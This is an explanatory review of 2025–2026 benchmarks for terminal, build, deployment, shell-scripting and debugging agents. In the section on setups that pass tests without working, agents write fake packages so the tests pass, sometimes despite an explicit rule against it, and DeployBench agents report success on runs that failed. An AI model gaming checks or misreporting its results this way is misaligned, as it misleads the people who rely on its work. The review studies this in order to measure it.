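One release task involved Caddy, a web server written in Go. The agent had to configure GoReleaser, a tool that builds and packages Go programs for different systems. Its configuration had valid syntax but omitted three build tags, `nobadger`, `nomysql` and `nopgx`, which exclude support for certain databases. The instruction mentioned build tags but didn't specify which ones, so the agent needed to know how Caddy's developers normally build it. Omitting the tags would not have caused an error that revealed the mistake.

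Tang and colleagues also read the logs of failed build runs and found three main causes:

- **Gaps in domain knowledge (37%).** Agents did not understand how build tools work internally, or misunderstood details of Java such as differences between versions. Maven-to-Gradle migrations were a typical case, because Maven plugins do things that the build file never mentions.
- **Toolchain and environment limits (33%).** Agents left behind malformed build files, missing dependencies or unused imports. Tang and colleagues blame test environments that lacked tools for checking configuration files.
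- **Planning (23%).** Agents fixed the first error and then lost track of the others, or stopped before the whole build worked.

The boundary between the last two groups is unclear. The Go compiler rejects unused imports, and Maven reports a build file that it cannot parse, so an agent that reran the build after its final change would normally see these errors without a separate checking tool. Some of the failures blamed on the environment may therefore have occurred because the agent stopped without checking its last change. Tang and colleagues note that their prompts did not require agents to fix, run and verify repeatedly, so better instructions might have prevented some of these failures.

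The models in DevOps-Gym date from 2025, but newer models show a similar gap. The September 2026 version of *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 136 deployment tasks, which involve turning finished application code into a running service. Of the tasks, 37 use a single Docker container, 43 use Docker Compose, which starts several containers together, and 56 use Kubernetes.

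The agent repairs a broken configuration in 70 tasks and writes a new one in 66. It receives a request from a fictional customer, a specification and the application's code. It has 35 to 55 tool calls and 20 to 35 minutes to finish. The harness then collects only the configuration files, deletes the running system and rebuilds it from those files. Any fix the agent made in a running container without changing the files is lost.

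| Model in FDE-Bench, September 2026 | All tasks | Repair | New configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75.0% | 87.1% | 62.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.8% | 87.1% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69.9% | 80.0% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.9% | 88.6% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.2% | 88.6% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.2% | 74.3% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52.9% | 68.6% | 36.4% |

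On average, the models passed 82.0% of repair tasks and 51.3% of tasks that required a new configuration. Every model did better at repair, by at least 20 percentage points. This is partly because Ding and colleagues made the repair tasks by damaging working configurations, so most of the design was already correct. The two groups also consist of different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder it is to design a given system than to repair it.

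The ten tasks that all seven models failed were new configurations. In a separate trial, Claude Opus 5 solved earlier versions of four of them, so some of the difficulty may disappear with stronger models.

### Whether a successful build means a working program

A program can build without errors and still fail to start or to do what its users need. FDE-Bench measures this difference by checking each deployment in stages. It tests whether the containers build, whether the services start and stay ready, whether they respond correctly, and whether the system meets other requirements, such as storing no passwords in plain text.

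The seven models made 952 attempts, and the build failed in only 52. Of the 900 that built, 261 (29%) failed a later check. The most common problem, in 110 attempts, was that the services never became stable. In another 97, the services started but behaved incorrectly.

Setup tools often use measures of success that miss such failures. Zhou and colleagues compared three tools' success signals, such as an installation command exiting with code zero, with the verdicts of their own judges. Success rates were 23 to 52 percentage points lower according to the judges, though the judges may have made some mistakes. The gap was largest for the setup method from a benchmark called EnvBench. With that method, 90% of projects passed a check that looks for missing imports without running the code, but only 38% passed when a judge tried to load the packages, which a project must be able to do before it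 is ready to use.

Agents also choose weak tests for themselves. In DeployBench, an agent sets up the software for a paper, and a hidden verifier then runs a small version of an experiment from that paper. The five models failed 181 of 255 attempts. In 99 of the failures, the verifier's general checks found no crash, compilation error or missing dependency, and only the check specific to the paper revealed the problem. The agent had stopped on its own in 102 failures, and in 60 of those it reported success.

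One of these tasks involved AdaLoRA, a method for fine-tuning language models. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the AdaLoRA library, tested it on a toy model and reported success. But the paper's experiment also needed software from Hugging Face, which the agent had not installed. The toy test passed because it used only what the agent had installed.

An agent can even make the project's own tests pass without a working setup. Matter created projects that needed a package the agent could not legitimately obtain. SetupX, using Qwen3.5-Plus, made the tests pass in all 16 runs, typically by writing a fake version of the package. When the prompt explicitly prohibited this, it still happened in 15 of 24 runs. In one, the agent quoted the rule and then decided that the fake package was "providing the missing dependency".

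Matter also built a simpler agent and tried different safeguards. Without safeguards, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna each cheated in all 16 runs. Neither cheated in 16 runs when the prompt prohibited fake packages and the agent had a tool that reported the problem and ended the run. The experiments show that passing tests are poor evidence of a working setup if the agent can write its own substitute for a missing part. They don't show how often agents fake packages in ordinary projects, because the experiments are small and Matter designed the tasks to be impossible.

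### Prepared containers and bare machines

TerminalWorld reports an 87.5% pass rate for environment setup, but part of the work was already done in its containers because Claude Code had repaired each one until the reference solution ran. TerminalWorld also discarded recordings that relied on inaccessible resources, so agents are less likely to encounter missing downloads, a common problem in real setup work.

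Preparation can introduce other problems. Chu and colleagues prohibited Claude Code from using fake programs or skipping real installations when it built the containers. Matter's results suggest that a prohibition alone may not be reliable, although human reviewers checked the 200 tasks used for the published scores.

The tasks in DeployBench are closer to setting up a new computer. The agent starts with a nearly bare virtual machine and may not use Docker. Of the 51 tasks, 22 need a working GPU, but the machine has no GPU drivers. Five tasks require the agent to compile and boot a custom Linux kernel, and the models passed these 24.0% of the time on average. Overall pass rates ranged from 7.8% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 51.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

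Setting up old software can require programming as well as finding the right packages. SILT, a data-storage system from 2011, relies on functions that the TBB programming library no longer provides. GPT-5.4 Mini fixed the simpler incompatibilities, then stopped and accurately reported partial success. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line file to translate the old function calls into modern C++, changed eight other files and got SILT to work.

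DeepSeek-V4-Pro was one of the eight models whose results make up TerminalWorld's 87.5% average, but it passed 47.1% of DeployBench tasks. TerminalWorld's prepared containers may explain some of this difference, but DeployBench also uses a different framework, sets limits of 10 to 60 minutes and requires an experiment to run. To measure the effect of preparation, researchers would have to test the same agent on the same projects in a prepared container and on a bare machine.

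## Shell scripting and automation

The models in TerminalWorld passed only 39.1% of scripting tasks. One reason may be that a shell script can produce the wrong output without printing an error, whereas a failed build usually prints one. The shell's complicated rules for quotation marks and special characters may also contribute, but they can't be the main explanation, because leading models rarely make quoting mistakes when their commands go straight to a shell.

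### How a shell reads a command

A shell rewrites a command before running it. Suppose a user has stored the text `timeout` in a variable called `word` and wants to collect the matching lines from several log files. The user types `grep -h "$word" *.log | sort > found.txt`. According to GNU's *Shell Operation*, Bash reads the line and then works in this order:

1. It splits the line into words and operators, using the quotation marks to decide which spaces and symbols belong to a word.
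2. It groups the words into commands, in this case `grep` and `sort`.
3. It performs expansions, which replace `$word` with `timeout` and `*.log` with the names of the matching files.
4. It sets up redirections, so the output of `sort` will go to `found.txt`.
5. It runs the commands and collects the exit code.

As a result, `grep` never receives the quotation marks, the dollar sign or the asterisk.

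Quotation marks determine which characters keep their special meaning. Between single quotes, every character is literal. Between double quotes, spaces and asterisks are literal, but a dollar sign still inserts the value of a variable. Both `$(...)` and backticks insert the output of the command they enclose. A single-quoted string can't contain a single quote, so the user has to close the string, add `\'` and open a new one.

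### Writing two exact lines to a file

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QuoteBench*, give an example of how these rules cause trouble. The task is to create a file called `out.txt` that contains exactly these two lines:

```
back\slash and `date` here
'single' "double" $(pwd) 100%
```

The obvious approach is to put the text between double quotes and print it with `echo`:

```
echo "back\slash and `date` here
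'single' "double" $(pwd) 100%" > out.txt
```

The shell treats the word between backticks as a command, so it runs `date` and inserts the current date and time. It also replaces `$(pwd)` with the name of the current directory. The quotation mark before `double` ends the string early and the one after it starts a new string, so both disappear. If the current directory is `/work`, the file will contain something like this:

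```
back\slash and Sat Dec  5 10:30:00 UTC 2026 here
'single' double /work 100%
```

The command returns an exit code of zero, because the shell did exactly what the command specified. A correct version uses single quotes:

```
printf '%s\n' 'back\slash and `date` here
'\''single'\'' "double" $(pwd) 100%' > out.txt
```

Each `'\''` closes the string, adds a literal single quote and reopens it. The `'%s\n'` makes `printf` print the text unchanged and add a line break. Without it, `printf` would treat the text's final percent sign as the start of a formatting code.

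### When a second shell reads the command

Agents often have to run commands on another machine, with `ssh server "..."`, or in a container, with `docker exec app sh -c "..."`. In both cases, the local shell reads the command first and removes a layer of quotation marks, so those marks no longer protect anything when a second shell reads the result.

According to the OpenBSD manual, `ssh` joins a remote command and its arguments with spaces and sends the result to the server. If a user types `ssh server rm "my notes.txt"`, the local shell removes the quotation marks and the server receives `rm my notes.txt`. The remote shell then tries to delete two files, `my` and `notes.txt`.

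Even the correct `printf` command fails if a program puts it between double quotes without escaping it and passes it to a second shell. Single quotes have no special meaning inside double quotes, so the first shell runs `date` and `pwd` and drops the quotation marks around `double`. The second shell then receives a valid command that writes the same wrong text as the `echo` version.

The program can prevent this by escaping every special character before it adds the outer quotation marks, or by saving the command in a script file and running the file.

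### Testing one command at a time

QuoteBench, published in August 2026, tests whether models can write commands that handle text with hazardous characters. It has 56 tasks in 14 families, including writing JSON, renaming files, searching text and recording changes in Git. Each family has one task with harmless text and three with hazardous characters. The model has to solve each task in a single reply and doesn't see the result.

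The verifiers check the exact final state, such as every byte of a file or the arguments a program received. They also reject solutions that leave extra files. To test the verifiers, Li and colleagues damaged correct results in 197 ways, for example by changing one byte, and the verifiers rejected every damaged result.

Six commercial models passed 95.4% to 99.3% of attempts when their commands went directly to Bash. These figures are averages over several reasoning settings, with three attempts at each task. The same models passed 85.7% to 98.0% when they put the command in a structured tool call, as many agent frameworks require. Gemini 3.5 Flash dropped the most, by 10 percentage points.

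Li and colleagues chose the task families after collecting 86 failures from their own coding sessions and screening 412 public reports. The tasks therefore cover real problems agents have, but the scores don't measure how often these problems occur in ordinary work.

### The same commands on two paths

A command can fail because the model wrote it badly or because an extra shell altered it. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues had eight models write commands for direct execution, then ran each command twice, first directly and then inserted into `bash -c "..."` without escaping.

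They also added one sentence to the prompt describing the extra shell, without giving advice on quoting. They then asked each model for new commands and ran these through the extra shell too.

| Model | Direct | Same commands, extra shell | New commands, extra shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 30.4% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 28.6% | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 30.4% | 89.3% |
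| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% | 25.0% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.4% | 28.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 26.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.6% | 19.6% | 14.3% |

The extra shell lowered pass rates by 55.4 to 73.2 points. Of the 415 commands that worked when run directly, 292 failed through the extra shell. Pass rates fell by at least 28.6 points even on the tasks with harmless text, because ordinary commands often contain double quotes or dollar signs. The losses were almost the same over a real `ssh` connection, differing by one task for one model. Correctly escaping the command or saving it in a temporary script eliminated the loss.

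Six of the eight models recovered 30.4 to 60.7 points when given information about the extra shell. Qwen3.5-27B recovered none, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored slightly lower than before.

GPT-5.6 Sol passed 53 of the 56 tasks directly, but only 17 of the same commands worked through the extra shell, a loss of 64.3 percentage points. Its new commands passed 51 tasks, a gain of 60.7 points. The net loss is 3.6 points, or two tasks, so without the middle column a reader might conclude that the extra shell hardly matters.

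GPT-5.6 Sol did well because it wrote different commands for the extra shell. Only 31 of the 56 new commands worked when Li and colleagues ran them directly, without that shell. The model also adapted its commands to the type of quotation mark. When the prompt specified that the outer marks were single quotes, 53 of its commands worked between single quotes and 10 between double quotes.

More reasoning can help a model adapt its commands to an extra shell, but it doesn't make commands written for direct execution any more reliable there. When the prompt mentioned the extra shell, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 39.3% of tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 94.6% at its highest. Its commands written for direct execution passed about 30% of tasks through the extra shell at either setting. So a capable agent can still fail if its framework adds a shell that the prompt doesn't mention.

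### Why quoting explains little of the scripting gap

The direct pass rates are the most relevant to TerminalWorld, whose models all used Terminus-2. Li and colleagues inspected Terminal-Bench's terminal code and found that commands go directly into an interactive shell. A second shell reads a command only if the agent uses something like `ssh` or `bash -c`. However, Terminus-2 requires the model to reply in JSON, which has its own quoting rules. The structured tool calls in QuoteBench are probably the closest comparison, and most models lost only a few points there.

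Small error rates can add up over the 13 or so commands in an average TerminalWorld scripting task. If each command were as likely to cause a quoting error as a QuoteBench task, and the agent never corrected a mistake, it would complete 13 commands without a quoting error 54% of the time at the lowest direct pass rate of the six commercial models (95.4%) and 91% of the time at the highest (99.3%).

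Both figures are above the actual pass rate of 39.1%, even though the assumptions are very pessimistic, because most commands in a real task contain nothing hazardous and an agent can inspect the result and try again. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tested in both TerminalWorld and QuoteBench's two-path experiment. They passed 56 and 55 of the experiment's 56 tasks directly, but only 53.5% and 55.0% of TerminalWorld tasks across all domains.

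Tests of longer scripts point the same way. BashBench, which Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BashCoder-R1*, introduced, has 773 tasks that require a single line of Bash and 179 that require a longer script. Each answer goes through three checks:

- Bash accepts the syntax.
- ShellCheck, a program that looks for risky code without running it, has no complaints.
- The script passes a functional test, which runs it and checks what it does.

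Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 91.1% of the functional tests for longer scripts, but only 56.4% of its scripts passed all three checks. The corresponding figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 were 89.4% and 60.9%. A script that didn't pass all three checks could still work. One of DeepSeek-V3.2's scripts counted lines correctly but got a ShellCheck warning because its `read` command lacked the option `-r`, which matters only if the input contains backslashes. ShellCheck's warnings are better evidence of how a script might fail on unusual input than of how it performs on ordinary input.

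The functional scores are probably somewhat too high. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, passed 89.9% of the functional tests for single-line tasks, but only 84.2% of its answers had valid syntax. Bash can't run a single line with invalid syntax, so either some tests accepted commands that didn't work or the two checks received different text. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the tests, and Yu and colleagues reviewed them by hand.

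Some BashBench tests are also too strict. Yu and colleagues identify 54 single-line tasks that models fail regardless of ability, because the tests require specific formatting or timing. This limits the score to 93.0%, which several models reached. The exact scores are therefore unreliable, but they suggest that short, clearly specified scripts are fairly easy for current models.

The scripting tasks in TerminalWorld are harder in other ways. The category includes more than shell scripts, and some agents never find the right utility. Silent errors, strict output formats and programs that expect typed input may also make the tasks harder, and these problems are more specific to scripting.

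### Wrong results with an exit code of zero

Many failed commands return an exit code of zero, which normally indicates success. In QuoteBench's test of the six commercial models, this happened in 23.4% to 47.0% of failed runs, depending on whether the model used a structured tool call and whether the command ran on Linux or macOS. Across all four combinations, the share was about a third.

The share is probably higher among tasks that an agent fails. When a command prints an error, the agent can fix it, as it does in the build-repair loop. If nothing looks wrong, the agent has no obvious reason to keep working, and the mistake stays in the final result. This would fit Chu and colleagues' finding, mentioned earlier, that two-thirds of failed runs followed a reasonable procedure but got some detail wrong.

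A shell script can easily produce a wrong result and still return an exit code of zero. For example, `uniq -c` groups repeated lines only if they are adjacent, so an agent that counts failed requests by hour without first sorting the hours can get several counts for the same hour, with no error message. Bash also returns the exit code of the last command in a pipeline by default, so if `grep` can't open a file but `sort` works, the pipeline returns zero. `grep` may still print an error message, but a script that checks only the exit code won't detect the problem.

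Li and colleagues ran ShellCheck, a static checker, on the commands that worked when run directly but failed through the extra shell. It flagged 34.6% of them. It missed the rest because each command was valid on its own and failed only when the framework inserted it into another command.

An agent can look for silent errors by comparing the output file with the instruction. This would reveal the missing quotation marks in `out.txt`, but it is less useful for a count or an average, because a wrong number looks much like a right one. To check a number, the agent would have to compute it a second way or try the script on a small input whose correct result it knows.

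Silent errors may explain why agents do better at building than at scripting, but the evidence is indirect. QuoteBench has no build tasks for comparison, and Chu and colleagues' figure covers all domains together. Researchers could test the explanation by comparing how often failed build runs and failed scripting runs in TerminalWorld ended without a visible error.

### Failed shell calls and exact formats

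In *STAGE-Claw*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 40 personal-assistant tasks, such as turning messy meeting notes into calendar events, reminders and a report. The agents worked with real applications on a computer, and 79.8% of their tool calls were shell calls.

Command or script errors caused 53.3% of the failed shell calls, and missing files or other resources caused 27.3%. The first category includes all kinds of badly constructed commands, so the share due to quoting is unknown. The figures also exclude commands that ran without error but did the wrong thing, so they are much better evidence about the reliability of individual calls than about why whole tasks fail.

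For whole tasks, Liang and colleagues found an invalid format in 75.0% of failed runs, typically malformed JSON, missing fields or wrong file names. But most failed runs had several faults, and 95.4% had a problem updating an application such as the calendar, so correcting the format alone would often not have been enough to pass.

In one run, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote a good report on a company's competitors and avoided most of the traps in the source material. The run still failed because the model saved the follow-up dates in a calendar file and the notes in a text file, when the task required entries in the Calendar and Notes applications.

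The rate of format errors was high partly because Liang and colleagues deliberately included difficulties such as strict field names, sorting rules and date formats in the tasks. They also turned off the models' reasoning where possible, which may have made careless mistakes more common.

Chu and colleagues also required every TerminalWorld instruction to specify where the results should go and how to structure them. Their verifiers are probably less strict than QuoteBench's, which reject a file if the final line break is missing. Claude Code wrote the TerminalWorld verifiers and was told to avoid fragile checks, such as exact matches on temporary output or tests that depend on the current time.

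These rules apply to every domain, so they can explain the low scripting rate only if scripting tasks have more demanding formats. This seems likely, because scripting tasks often produce a data file, and nothing checks its layout until the verifier runs. Build tasks mainly produce a program, and the compiler rejects many mistakes along the way. Confirming this would require counting format errors in each domain.

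### Programs that wait for typed input

Some of TerminalWorld's scripting tasks involve programs that expect typed input. Suppose an installer asks for a directory and then asks the user to confirm with `y`. A script can supply both answers through a pipe:

```
printf '/opt/app\ny\n' | ./install
```

Piping prepared answers into an interactive program works only if the agent knows every question and its order in advance. For example, an agent might send an installer `/opt/app` as the installation directory, followed by `y`. If the installer first asks the user to accept a licence, it will read `/opt/app` as the answer to that question and `y` as the directory. It might then install the program in a directory called `y` and return an exit code of zero. Some programs also read passwords directly from the terminal and ignore piped input.

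The `expect` utility can solve both problems. It waits for a particular prompt before sending each answer, and the program behaves as if a person were typing. But the agent has to specify the text of each prompt, so it usually needs to run the program once to see them. If it gets the wording wrong, the script may wait until it times out.

The framework affects how hard it is for an agent to answer a command's interactive questions. With Terminus-2, the agent can read one question and answer it before the next one appears. If the framework waits for each command to finish, the agent must prepare all the answers in advance. The agent must also do this on Terminus-2 if the task requires a reusable script.

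It isn't clear how much this contributes to the low scripting rate. QuoteBench excludes interactive programs, and TerminalWorld leaves out the full-screen ones. Researchers could compare TerminalWorld's scripting tasks with and without typed input. They would probably need the full benchmark, because the verified subset has too few scripting tasks to show anything but a very large difference.

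## Debugging and monitoring running software

Debugging means working backward from a symptom, such as a crash or a slow response, to a cause that isn't shown on the screen. Agents do this fairly well when an error message or bug report narrows the search, but much worse when they have to watch a program for several minutes or deal with several faults at once.

### From a symptom to its cause

Programmers typically debug in five steps:

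1. Reproduce the problem, so that they can trigger it at will.
2. List the possible causes.
3. Make an observation whose result depends on which cause is the real one.
4. Fix the cause.
5. Repeat the first step to confirm that the problem is gone.

Most of this is easy when the problem is a compile error, such as the missing OpenSSL file in the build-repair loop. The agent can reproduce the error and confirm the fix just by running `make` again, and it hardly needs the second and third steps.

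A memory leak, in which a program keeps memory it no longer needs, is much harder to diagnose. Tang and colleagues give the example of a file server whose developers add a cache for downloads of 2 MB or more and forget to empty it. The server works normally until it runs out of memory, which can take days, and it may produce no error message before then.

Suppose an agent runs `ps` and finds that the server is using 600 MB. The server may always need that much, it may have a cache that stops growing at 1 GB, or it may have a leak. The agent can't tell which from one reading, because a leak shows up as growth over time. If later readings are 700 and 800 MB, the agent can rule out constant memory use, but not a cache that is still filling.

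The agent can learn more by making requests of its own. Suppose that downloading 50 small files leaves memory use unchanged, while downloading 50 different 2 MB files adds 100 MB. This doesn't prove there is a leak, because programs often keep freed memory for reuse. But if 50 more large files add another 100 MB, the server isn't reusing the first 100 MB. If downloading the same files again adds nothing, the server is probably keeping a copy of each one. To rule out a cache with a limit, the agent has to keep downloading new files past any plausible limit or read the code.

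### Watching a running program

The monitoring tasks in DevOps-Gym require the agent to observe a server repeatedly with tools such as `top`, `free` and `ps`, then write the type of problem, such as a CPU spike or slow disk access, to a file. Some of the servers are healthy. Tang and colleagues left out crashes because an error log would make them too easy to identify. The faults they injected appear within 5 to 15 minutes, and three engineers confirmed that the tools were enough to detect each problem.

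The best agent's pass rate of 20.56% is barely above the roughly 20% expected from random guessing, since the prompt defines five types of problem. Most of the other agents scored well below 20%, which can happen if an agent favours one wrong answer or doesn't write an answer.

Tang and colleagues read the logs of failed runs and found four causes:

- **One-off commands (37%).** The agent ran a command such as `top` once instead of monitoring continuously.
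- **Premature conclusions (26%).** The agent answered without monitoring the server or before finishing its diagnosis.
- **Misread data (26%).** The agent collected the right measurements but analysed them wrongly or not at all.
- **Coarse sampling (11%).** The agent took readings 10 to 60 seconds apart and missed short events.

In about three-quarters of these failures, the agent didn't collect enough data to identify the problem. Infrequent readings can easily miss a recurring problem. If the processor is busy for two seconds in every minute and the agent takes an instantaneous reading every 30 seconds, the readings always fall at the same two points in the cycle, so the chance of catching a busy period is only 1 in 15, however long the agent continues.

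Frequent readings can also use up an agent's context if it prints them all. In one run, an agent recorded processor use, memory and open files in three logs. The processor log grew by about 20 lines per second, so eight minutes of readings would produce roughly 10,000 lines. The agent printed this log, ran out of context and continued from a summary of its earlier work. It then reported a processor problem without opening the other two logs.

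Tang and colleagues treat this volume of log text as a basic difficulty for language models. But an agent can avoid reading much of it by using a short script to extract the lowest, highest and latest values from each log, so the failure may be partly a scripting problem.

### Fixing bugs in Java and Go

In DevOps-Gym's issue-resolving tasks, the agent can read the code and has to fix bugs in Java or Go projects. OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet fixed 23.87% of these bugs. It had scored 70.4% on SWE-Bench-Verified, which uses Python projects.

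Tang and colleagues suggest that models have seen more Python in training and that Java and Go projects are harder to build. They also suspect that models had already seen some of the SWE-Bench-Verified solutions. To reduce this risk in their own benchmark, they tested whether models could complete excerpts from candidate projects and excluded the projects that models seemed to have memorised. They also removed the version history, which can contain the fix. The two benchmarks also contain different bugs, so the 47-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the programming language alone.

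The Python score is also out of date. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% on SWE-Bench-Verified, according to the website Digital Applied (2026). Without a new run on the Java and Go tasks, it isn't clear how much of the gap remains.

Agents were even worse at writing tests for the same bugs, and the best one succeeded for only 13.87% of them. This task resembles the first step of debugging, because the agent has to work out how to trigger the problem without seeing the corrected code. An agent can sometimes skip this step when writing a fix, especially if the bug report hints at the solution.

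DevOps-Gym also has end-to-end tasks, in which an agent must repair a build, identify a performance problem in the running program, fix it and write a test. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini each attempted 14 of these, and neither completed any. Across the 28 attempts, they passed the build stage 19 times, monitoring 8 times, fixing 4 times and testing 3 times.

Tang and colleagues conclude that agents can't carry information from one stage to the next. The 0% result is weak evidence for this, because even if success at each stage were independent of the others, the stage scores would imply only about 0.08 complete passes in 28 attempts. Three of the four successful fixes also followed a wrong diagnosis. Tang and colleagues attribute such cases to coincidence, since different performance problems can look similar in the code.

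### Diagnosing faults in 2026

Newer models often find the cause of a fault in a large system, although none of the 2026 tests repeats DevOps-Gym's monitoring tasks. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 problems in live Kubernetes systems, and the agent must submit a written diagnosis and then repair the system. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed 72.6% of the faults and repaired 75.6%, but did both in only 60.7% of runs. A language model graded the diagnoses with a checklist, and its verdicts matched a human expert's on 95% of a sample of 100.

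Clark and colleagues also ran the problems with noise (brief disturbances unrelated to the fault). Claude Code's diagnosis rate fell by 10 points, while its repair rate hardly changed. All the agents tended to treat the first plausible abnormality as the cause.

In one problem, an online shop's website is missing the setting that contains the address of the shopping-cart service. Stratus, an agent built for this kind of work, noticed that another service had a suspiciously low memory limit, changed the limit and never found the missing setting. Codex looked at records of individual requests and saw that calls to the cart were failing even though every service was running, which suggested a problem with the connection between the services. Codex then restored the setting.

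Agents can also repair a system without understanding the fault. They fixed the problem 35% to 59% of the time after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 69% to 88% after a correct one. Sometimes they applied a standard remedy for a familiar symptom, and sometimes they saw that the problem persisted and tried another explanation. A high repair rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent can diagnose faults.

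Unfamiliar faults were much harder. Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the problems from older benchmarks, but only 28.2% of those with new types of fault. In one new problem, a disk occasionally returned errors when programs read from it. Claude Code and Stratus blamed the application's error handling and never proposed checking the disk. However, the size of the drop is uncertain, because only 13 problems had new types of fault and Claude Code scored 48.7% on them when noise was present.

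A correct diagnosis can also lack supporting evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models diagnostic tools to investigate recordings of 754 faults. The best model identified both the faulty component and the type of fault in 78% of cases on one application and 68% on another. Performance faults and code faults were among the hardest. In about 30% of all cases, GPT-5 gave the right answer without collecting all the evidence needed to confirm it. The models could choose from a list of components and fault types, which probably made correct guesses easier.

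Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) is closer to ordinary command-line work. The agent uses shell commands to search saved logs, measurements and configuration files from a failed Kubernetes system. In one task, users can't reach a website. The alerts show when the problem began, the logs narrow the problem to traffic reaching the website, and the configuration files contain a network rule that blocks that traffic.

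ITBench-AA's scoring penalises vague answers. An agent that misses any true cause gets zero. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its listed causes that are correct, so an agent that lists one true cause and one false one gets 50%. When the benchmark launched in May, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, at 47%. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

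Longer investigations didn't produce better answers. In the May results, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per task and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Models that kept searching tended to add symptoms or other false causes to their answers. In DevOps-Gym, however, agents often stopped too early, so the right amount of investigation seems to depend on whether each new observation rules out a possible cause.

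Scores are much higher on a 2026 test, Edge Delta's *RCA Bench*, where GPT-6 Astra was right in all 108 trials and Gemini 4 Argon later matched it. The trials include misleading evidence and incidents that no code change caused. Edge Delta, which designed the test, sells monitoring software. The agent's main job is to identify the code change that caused an incident, and the record of recent changes presumably narrows the search to a few candidates. The perfect scores may reflect this easier search, better models or both.

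### Several faults at once

Most of these tests give the agent one incident and wait for its answer. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces about 60 faults over an hour, with roughly six active at any time. Each fault lasts 4 to 12 minutes before the test removes it. The agent runs every two minutes, for up to 110 seconds, and has to work out from a stream of alerts which symptoms belong together.

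For each fault, an agent earned a third of the credit for linking it to the right alerts, a third for locating its cause, and a third for repairing it in time. The best system, which used fixed rules to group the alerts and the model Kimi K2.5 to diagnose them, scored 41.3 out of 100. It linked 77.5% of faults to their alerts and located the cause of 49.1%, but repaired only 1.7%.

The highest repair rate was 2.4%, reached by a system of fixed rules with no language model. That system also had the second-highest overall score, 33.5. Claude Code and Codex scored between 8.1 and 20.4. Some agents made the service worse for users than if they had done nothing.

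Slow repair was part of the problem. In one run, Claude Code identified the right service, then tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the test's safety rules rejected. It finally restored the previous version two minutes before the test removed the fault, too late for the repair to take effect.

Tian and colleagues made the schedule much harsher than a typical hour of real work, and they tested only Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. A simple agent using Kimi K2.5 did better with fewer faults. It linked, located and repaired 16.7% of faults when a run had five, 6.7% when it had ten, and none when it had about 60. The shorter runs differed in other ways too, so the number of faults may not explain the whole drop.

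### Recovering from their own errors

Agents also have to debug problems that they cause themselves. Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ReTerm*, measured how often agents recovered from five types of error on Terminal-Bench 2.0:

- **Planning:** misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach.
- **Tool use:** running an invalid command or giving it the wrong arguments.
- **Implementation:** writing faulty or incomplete code or configuration.
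- **Verification:** missing an error because a check was absent, inadequate or misread.
- **Resource management:** wasting so much time or so many turns that the task remains unfinished.

The researchers' best model was a version of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, that they trained specifically to recover from its own failures. It recovered from at most 32% of errors in every category except tool use, where it did better. The original model and one with standard training recovered less often in all five categories. A language model judged the recoveries, and the researchers checked its judgements by hand.

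The higher rate for tool use makes sense, because an invalid command usually produces an error message immediately, while a verification error is by definition one that the agent's checks didn't reveal. In one task, the agent had to create a web page that automatically opened an alert box. It ran a test file that exited with code zero and took this as success, even though the file had printed no test results. The model with standard training then submitted the page, while the recovery-trained model opened it in a browser and found that no alert appeared.

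These rates probably understate what leading agents can do. The recovery-trained model passed 34.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, while GPT-5.5 has scored 82.7%. But the difference between error types may well hold for larger models, since they depend on the same error messages.

### Visible errors with hidden causes

In *AgentScript-Eval* (2026), agents did better at repairing programs than at writing them, which suggests that debugging is not hard in itself. The test has 100 tasks in AgentScript, a language that Salesforce customers use to build chatbots. Models have seen little AgentScript in training. The tasks involve writing a program from a description, debugging one that doesn't compile, or optimising one that runs but misbehaves.

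| Claude Opus 4.8 in AgentScript-Eval | Writing | Debugging | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no tools | 0.0% | 22.5% | 53.3% |
| Agent that can compile and run its program | 16.7% | 25.0% | 60.0% |
| Agent with the best language guide | 10.0% | 45.0% | 53.3% |

Writing a program was the hardest task in all three setups, probably because the other tasks supply a mostly correct program. Error messages are much less useful to an agent that doesn't know what correct code looks like. In debugging, the ability to compile and run the program raised the pass rate by only 2.5 points, while the best guide to the language added another 20.

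The "optimisation" tasks in this test are another form of debugging. Each program contains one fault that the compiler accepts, such as a lookup that needlessly requires user confirmation, and the prompt describes the symptom. Claude Opus 4.8 did better on these tasks than on programs with compiler errors, which seems to contradict the idea that visible errors make debugging easier.

However, the programs in the debugging tasks typically contained three faults, and the agent had to fix them all. An agent that fixed each fault 60% of the time would fix all three about 22% of the time if the faults were independent, which is close to the actual 25%. So the number of faults could explain most of the difference.

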